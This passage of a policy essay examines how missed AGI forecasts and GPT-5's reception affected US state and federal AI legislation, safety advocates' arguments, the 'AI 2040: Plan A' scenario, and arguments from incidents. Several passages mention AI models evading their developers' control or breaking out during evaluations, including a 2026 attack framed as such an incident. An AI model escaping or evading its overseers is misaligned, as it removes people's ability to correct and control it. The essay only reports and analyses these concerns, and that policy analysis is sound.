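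The rest of Thierer's testimony sets out which state rules Congress should override. He would begin with rules on frontier models, because they affect people outside the state and state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety of those models, with extra powers and money if Congress chose. He also left room for federal transparency requirements. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, doubted that the institute could do the work after the administration's cuts.

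In a footnote, Thierer cites McCune's *The Precautionary Empire* on the paperwork burden on small companies, not for its mockery of talk about killer robots.

Thierer told the subcommittee that nobody wanted 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration. This is a good argument for having one regulator instead of 50, but a poor one for light regulation, because drug makers and aircraft manufacturers need those agencies' approval before they can sell their products. SB 53 requires no such approval.

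The most persuasive case against state laws came from Lieu, and it did not depend on when AGI might arrive. He asked how a company with a single model could comply if one state required no tests of a new model, another required tests in 27 areas and a third required tests in 35. Richards admitted that it would be very challenging and said he would welcome a reasonable federal law.

In his written testimony, Richards (2025) used uncertainty to argue against preemption. Opponents of regulation often say that legislators should wait until they know more, and he agreed that "now is the time to learn". But he thought Congress could learn most by letting states try different rules. A long ban on state laws is also a decision made on poor evidence, and it would stop the experiments that could improve the evidence.

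It is modest evidence that these witnesses did not mention failed forecasts. Suppose we begin undecided about whether the argument was common among opponents of state laws. If it was common, each opponent had a 50% chance of using it in an opening statement, and if it was rare, a 5% chance. Thierer, Frazier and Fabrizio all left it out, which should lower our estimate that it was common from 50% to

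0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.95³) = 13%.

Thierer and Frazier had written articles together, so they were not independent. Counting them as one person lowers the estimate only to 22%.

### The state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release. That period was the best opportunity for the claim that AGI fears had been disproved to stop a frontier AI law. The claim did not stop SB 53, although it might have changed a few votes or weakened a clause.

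SB 53 may have survived because it asked for little. A legislator did not have to expect AGI soon to think that companies should publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Even opponents of state regulation liked parts of the bill. Eleven days before the signing, Frazier told the House subcommittee that SB 53 was the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen and praised its protections for whistleblowers. Kiley found "some decent ideas" in it, including incident reporting.

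Some companies and trade groups lobbied against SB 53 or tried to limit its reach. Transformer reported in mid-August that the Consumer Technology Association had urged Newsom to oppose it and four other AI bills. When Fabrizio addressed Congress a month later, she complained of conflicting laws and the cost to small firms. The association's letter may have made the same case, but that is a guess. According to a Politico report that Transformer summarised, OpenAI suggested in its own letter that California should treat the company as compliant because it had signed the EU's code of practice and other agreements. That argument is about duplicated rules and would apply equally if AGI were imminent.

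New York weakened its RAISE Act after GPT-5 launched. The legislature had passed the act in June 2025, two months before the launch, so disappointment with GPT-5 cannot have affected that vote. But Governor Hochul's amendments, which dropped the ban on risky releases, came in December. If any change to an American frontier AI law came from the belief that AGI was further away, it was most likely this one.

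Hochul's concern about differing state rules explains the amendments better than a belief that the dangers had been disproved. On 10 September she told Bloomberg TV that it was "hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does", and that this would not inspire innovation, a remark Thierer quotes in his testimony. That concern would give her a reason to match New York's law to California's, which the amendments largely did. If she had thought the dangers disproved, she would have had less reason to adopt California's text, which covers models that evade their developer's control.

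Industry lobbying and the threat of federal preemption probably mattered too, but their influence is hard to separate from Hochul's own preferences. A letter, speech or drafting note that cited GPT-5 against the original bill would make the missed-forecast explanation much more plausible.

The EU has also postponed part of its AI Act, but the delay concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. The duties on general-purpose models took effect as planned in August 2025. Transformer reported in June of that year that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was calling for a pause, so the campaign for a delay began before GPT-5 was released. The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. That reason does not depend on whether AGI is close, although some European politicians may also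 have felt less urgency about AI in general.

### New attempts at preemption

After the moratorium failed, its supporters had to decide whether to offer anything in place of the state laws. At the September hearing, Raskin objected that a moratorium would wipe out those laws without a national law to replace them. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, largely agreed, saying that preemption without a solution "would not be well received". Issa wanted preemption badly, so his concession suggests why it was hard to pass.

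Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out again. In December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and used federal funding to pressure the states. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the order as having preempted most state AI laws, but a president cannot override a state law on his own.

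Before GPT-5 came out, the Trump administration had already proposed withdrawing federal funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules. StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* notes that the proposal was in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in late July 2025. GPT-5 may have made officials more confident in this policy.

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, suspected that some companies wanted preemption so that they could then obstruct Congress and face no rules at all. She offered no proof, but a company could benefit from that outcome whatever it believed about AGI. Republicans disagreed too, which alone could have stopped a bill. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming senator who favours some preemption, said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that even members who shared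 her view could not agree on how much.

Few members of Congress may have followed the argument about AGI closely enough for it to affect their votes. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed that perhaps 25 of some 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy, MeriTalk reported. Members who had never heard of *AI 2027* could hardly have changed their minds over its revised dates. But a headline about GPT-5 may easily sway a member who knows little about AI, and a small group of specialists can strongly influence how the others vote.

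By 2026 some of the talk in Congress was about AI being too powerful. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House roundtable with AI executives and academics, held while other members were debating the war with Iran. The conversation soon turned to the possibility that AI would "dwarf every other challenge facing the country". One roundtable does not show what the whole House thought, but people who believed that GPT-5 had ruled out that possibility seem unlikely to have had this conversation.

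Two federal proposals followed that summer, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in June and the FRONTIER Act in July. Both came about ten months or more after GPT-5 launched, and after Mythos had alarmed the White House, so disappointment with GPT-5 is unlikely to explain much in either. Obernolte had been working on a national framework for some time. He and Lieu had also led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which agreed on more than 80 recommendations before GPT-5 launched.

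The executive branch relied on voluntary measures. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that officials and companies were still working on the voluntary framework that Trump's June order required by 1 August. The White House insisted it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Companies still felt they had to keep the government happy, so the lack of a binding law did not mean officials had stopped worrying about what the models could do.

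Public opinion may explain more of these outcomes than AGI forecasts do. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that politicians claim to lead but usually follow the voters, and move quickly when opinion shifts. OpenAI has an interest in how people see this debate, but his account fits the evidence fairly well. In polls, most Americans wanted AI safety even if it slowed development, and Republican governors with no particular interest in AGI had defended their power to protect consumers. A legislator who wanted those voters' support had little to gain by pointing out that a forecaster had moved a date from 2028 to 2030.

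## How safety advocates responded

Almost a year before they could point to the incidents of 2026, safety advocates had to answer the claim that events had refuted them. Some disputed the claim, as Zvi did with trend data in August 2025. Others changed their arguments to depend less on a date.

### Relief and frustration after GPT-5

In late 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, for an MIT Technology Review series on hype. They included Hinton, Toner and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI scientist. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an Obsolete post in which Lovely republished the article's opening, reports that most of them expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher.

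The safety advocates Lovely picked had not changed their minds about the danger. They still wanted stronger regulation and generally thought the disappointment with GPT-5 was a distraction. These views are unsurprising, since they were some of the movement's best-known members. Their comments on timing are more informative, because White House advisers were using that point against them. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, gave a similar account to the Irish Examiner in January 2026, saying that many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how "jagged" AI is, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others.

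Kokotajlo was angrier, telling Lovely that AI policy "seems to be getting worse" and calling the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". That was unfair to Sacks, who had described the market mostly accurately and written that things could change. Krishnan's post deserved harsher criticism, but Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved to 2030 by November, so he too doubted that AGI was only a year or two away.

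Safety advocates welcomed the extra time but were frustrated by the direction of policy. These reactions were compatible, because extra years help only if people use them to prepare, and the advocates feared that officials would treat the delay as a reason not to.

### Separating the danger from the date

Some of the interviewees said that critics had misunderstood them, and that their case had never depended on AGI being imminent. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about controlling AI, said the case "isn't about imminence". Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, "We should have a lot of people working on this." She added that expectations for AGI had moved from many decades away to between a few years and 20 years away. A delay of a year or two is small compared with that change.

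Russell's logic holds, at least for rules such as incident reporting, which make sense whether AGI is near or far. His account of what advocates had been saying is less convincing. Two weeks after GPT-5's release, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reported in The Atlantic that Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". Anthropic had put its forecast directly before its call for ambitious policies. Kokotajlo's view of the danger also seems to depend partly on the date. One sympathetic forecaster recalled him saying on a podcast that he would be much less pessimistic if superintelligence came after 2030.

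Not every advocate's case depended on AGI being imminent, but several relied heavily on that claim to argue for urgency. Russell can fairly reply that he speaks only for himself. A legislator who heard Tegmark in August and Russell in December could still ask how urgent the matter remained.

Disappointing releases don't disprove an argument that gives no date for AGI, but such an argument also gives legislators less reason to hurry. If the median date for AGI were 30 years away, with the same chance in every year until it arrives, the chance of its arriving within five years would be 11%. A five-year rule that had no benefit before AGI arrived would then have to avert a loss about nine times its cost to break even. Toner's remark is therefore a good argument for research and for building up expertise in government, but a much weaker one for an expensive rule that has to start at once.

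Advocates who stop giving dates for AGI also invite the complaint that nothing could prove them wrong. They can answer it by naming other evidence that would change their minds, such as several generations of more capable models that never try to get around their developers' controls, even in tests designed to elicit such attempts.

### Revising in public

The AI Futures Project continued to publish dates and reported each change, with a graph of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians over time. This is sound practice because anyone can check whether the forecasters admit their changes. The snow-forecast experiment also suggests that people forgive a revised forecast more readily than a wrong one. In the short run, though, the team's openness helped produce the January 2026 headlines about a delayed doomsday.

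In 2025 a reader urged the team to rename the scenario something like "If AI was 2027", warning that people who learned of the new dates late would think the team was changing its predictions to match events. Kokotajlo disliked the idea because he thought it had serious drawbacks and would repeat what the team had said since the launch, but he added that "maybe we just need to suck it up and do it". He also mentioned plans for a second scenario, set in 2032, to represent Lifland's median. The reader's warning proved largely correct when the January stories appeared.

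News of the later revision to earlier dates spread more slowly. In August 2026 Kevin Frazier, who had told Congress that states should not regulate AI development, interviewed Kokotajlo on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Frazier said that the *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later a few times and asked whether Kokotajlo would "delay" them further. He did not mention that the April revision had moved them earlier, although he had interviewed the team before and knew its work well.

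Kokotajlo responded by pointing to the graph of his past forecasts. His median for AGI was back down to about 2028, and he thought it would probably arrive by 2030 but probably not by the end of 2027. He also noted that *AI 2027* has nothing like self-improving AI until the middle of 2027, so its absence in the summer of 2026 meant little. Because his forecast history was published, Frazier's audience did not have to take his word for this.

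Advocates can also check other people's records. At the start of 2026 a writer for The Argument reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and was struck by how badly the ones based on mere feeling had done. As examples of bad reasoning, the writer cited people who hate AI and conclude that it won't affect the economy, and people who like technology and conclude that it will make everyone richer without much disruption. Such criticism is far more credible when it comes from people who publish their own errors.

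### The quarrel over the title

Yudkowsky made the harshest criticism of the name *AI 2027* from inside the movement. In the comments on his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that he had thought the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He had not objected at the time because he expected no one to listen.

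Kokotajlo was fairly confident that the team would have listened. It had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, before choosing a title. In an internal survey, Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, then "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than the title they used. Yudkowsky said his own silence may have been a mistake.

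Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was being too easy on himself. Yudkowsky had never published a median estimate, but he had made a bet about 2030 and once tweeted about children who might not live to see kindergarten. The commenter took these to imply a date between 2028 and 2030, and argued that people should count it against him if AGI comes after 2037. That seems fair, because a forecaster who hints at a date gets much of the attention he would get for a prediction, but less of the blame if the date is wrong.

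One of Kokotajlo's co-authors conceded more. A critic had worried that by 2028 people might take AI alignment as seriously as they took the Mayan apocalypse in 2013. The co-author called this a very reasonable concern and wrote that focusing on 2027 was plausibly a mistake. In the co-author's view, the team should have made its uncertainty clearer or rewritten the scenario with later dates once Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028. In September 2026, Hyden did compare AI warnings to the Mayan calendar.

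Others defended the choice. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can take the problem seriously and everyone can see if they were wrong. Kokotajlo told a reader that he had "honestly thought the timeline was that short". He explained that the draft was finished in December 2024 and then edited for months. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed hypothesis is useful even if that hypothesis is unlikely.

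These are good defences of publishing a scenario with dates in it, but weaker defences of the title, because by the launch Kokotajlo no longer thought a take-off by the end of 2027 was as likely as not. A co-author argued that a scenario can fairly be set in any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, as long as the authors are open about it. The team was open about it, but only in the text.

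Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI who thought the dates were too early, told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI is clearly no longer a "normal technology" by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and if it still looks like one, calling the forecast "AI 2029" would not have helped. He may be right about both outcomes, but the team's own grading suggests something in between, with AI close to automating programming at the end of 2027 and take-off still a year or more away. Critics could then declare the forecast wrong in January 2028, just before the part that matters most, and a later year in the title would have spared the team a good deal of trouble.

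### Demonstrations, tests and disclosure

Soon after GPT-5's release, another advocate proposed relying less on the public's impression of each new model. The advocate expected more disappointing releases on the way to AGI and thought governments could not plan sensibly if their concern rose and fell with every product. ChatGPT had served as a warning because anyone could see that it was new. Later reasoning models had not served as warnings, and the advocate guessed that people need some technical knowledge to notice how much better they were.

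The proposals included demonstrations that officials can try for themselves. CivAI, a non-profit, already builds these for deepfakes and phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password. The writer also wanted the law to require companies to tell governments when they expect a large increase in capability. The writer still saw a role for forecasts and called for more vivid stories like *AI 2027*, while admitting that it was too early to measure what such stories achieve.

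A demonstration doesn't depend on a predicted date for AGI. An official who watches an AI write a convincing message that appears to come from her bank doesn't need to trust anyone's judgement about AGI, but the demonstration may still mislead her. A video of a model doing something alarming looks the same whether the model does it in 1 run out of 200 or in 150. Advocates who choose which run to show can therefore exaggerate a danger without saying anything false. Officials also learn very little from demonstrations of phishing and deepfakes about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

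Systematic tests are better evidence, because the testers can report how often something happened and what they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, checking, among other things, how well they can act on their own and how easily users can get around the safeguards. Advocates who rely on such tests also have to accept reassuring results, such as OpenAI's finding that its open models added little biological risk.

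Required disclosure is the part of this approach that sceptics can most easily accept. Even someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away can support a duty to publish test results. The drawback for advocates is that disclosure alone would not prevent a company from reporting an alarming result in full and releasing the model anyway.

### Plan A and its dates

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, led by Thomas Larsen. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* repeats the point. The cited year is when the team would like superintelligence to arrive. In the scenario, it arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not act.

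In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates argue over whether to race ahead, slow down by a few months while keeping a lead over China, hold China back by force or sabotage, shut AI development down, or make a deal, which is the option the authors want. Kokotajlo explained on the Lawfare podcast how the deal would work. New AI chips would go only to data centres that inspectors from several countries could watch. Companies would do all new research and training there and publish it. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that they would disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. Centres used only to answer customers' questions would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training.

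If the deal collapsed after years of cautious growth, the world would have far more computing power and a race would go faster. Frazier borrowed the researcher Tom Davidson's phrase "dry tinder" for this danger. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. By that estimate, a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast, and a year-long take-off would take five or six weeks. The plan therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

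In *AI 2040*, AI systems are as good as top human professionals in basically every field by 2035, which is AGI under almost any definition. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A critic who quotes the title *AI 2040* as a new AGI forecast would be wrong about the year AGI arrives in it and would also be mistaking the document for a forecast.

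The plan still depends heavily on dates. Larsen's median estimate for superintelligence was 2030. Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner, said the team was uncertain and wanted its scenarios to use different years. If superintelligence would not arrive before 2045, a treaty to hold it back until 2040 would delay nothing and still impose inspectors on every new data centre. If it would arrive in 2028, a deal that waits for the winner of that year's election would come too late. Russell's claim that the case isn't about imminence cannot be used to defend this plan. If 2030 ends with neither a treaty nor superintelligence, critics will be able to cite it as another missed date.

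Kokotajlo expressed regrets on the podcast within a month. He said that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation should probably have come first, partly because it would make a deal easier to get. He also thought the researcher Richard Ngo might be right that the team's talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suspected that much of it was too "out there" to persuade politicians. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

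He may be right that somebody has to work out a plan on this scale, but the plan is a poor answer to people who call frontier AI rules alarmist. It lets them criticise missile-proof treaties and data centres in Mongolia, when the laws in force require a company to publish a safety plan.

### Arguing from incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave advocates stronger evidence than a forecast. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post from later that summer or autumn, describes how the attack changed its writer's mind. The writer works for an organisation focused on AI safety but had privately doubted the extreme scenarios, and had found the idea that an AI might break out during a laboratory evaluation "ridiculous". After the incident, the writer thought a serious loss of control was the default outcome unless society responded.

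The writer is candid about how the change came about, describing their beliefs as "heavily vibes based". The post also overreaches in places. The writer thought real events were running ahead of *AI 2027* because the scenario's AI is not found to be capable of escaping until early 2027. But that is only one detail that came early, and the team's own comparison across many measures put events behind schedule. The writer had also spent years reading about the danger before a vivid event moved them, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a senator would respond.

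The post's writer complained that OpenAI disclosed things only when outsiders forced it to, and that the public might never have learned of the attack if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Nobody can know whether that is true, but a voluntary system leaves disclosure to the company with the most to lose. This is a direct argument for compulsory incident reports that is hard to answer and doesn't depend on any view about AGI.

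Unlike forecasts, incidents can support the case for regulation only after someone has been harmed. If 2027 passes without another serious breach, opponents can also say that the companies have fixed the problem, and advocates who argued only from incidents will have little to say in reply. The writer added that even if a warning works, forming coalitions and passing laws may take too long to keep up with the technology.

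Kokotajlo's estimates roughly show how much he thought the attack had changed. Before it, he gave Plan A a 15% chance and an unrestrained race 30%. By early August, he had moved them to 18% and 20%, so Plan A gained only three of the ten points the race lost. He was also encouraged by a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, which about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed and OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed. The petition came out after both Plan A and the attack, so it is poor evidence that the plan persuaded anyone.

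### Evidence that the responses worked

No published poll or experiment comparing these ways of arguing has turned up. A useful test would show each of four similar groups of voters or legislative staff one kind of argument (a warning with a date, a warning without one, a set of test results or an account of an incident) and then ask every group about the same bill. The polls in which most Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development cannot show which argument produced that preference.

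The dated scenario in *AI 2027* appears to have gotten attention. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read it. But the administration went on to oppose state AI laws, so reaching him was not enough to change its policy. Marcus thinks such warnings did harm by drowning out calmer predictions, though he has not shown how large the effect was.

Legislators moved from strict bills to transparency laws, as advocates of disclosure wanted, but the timing does not suggest that they were responding to missed AGI dates. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024, nearly a year before GPT-5, and its supporters came back with the milder SB 53. New York's later amendments mainly brought its law into line with California's. The laws suggest that legislators will accept disclosure more easily than a ban on risky releases.

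Mythos changed the White House's course in 2026, which forecasts had not done. This is the strongest sign in favour of arguing from demonstrated capability. Advocates cannot take much credit for the change, because it was prompted by a company's product rather than their campaign.
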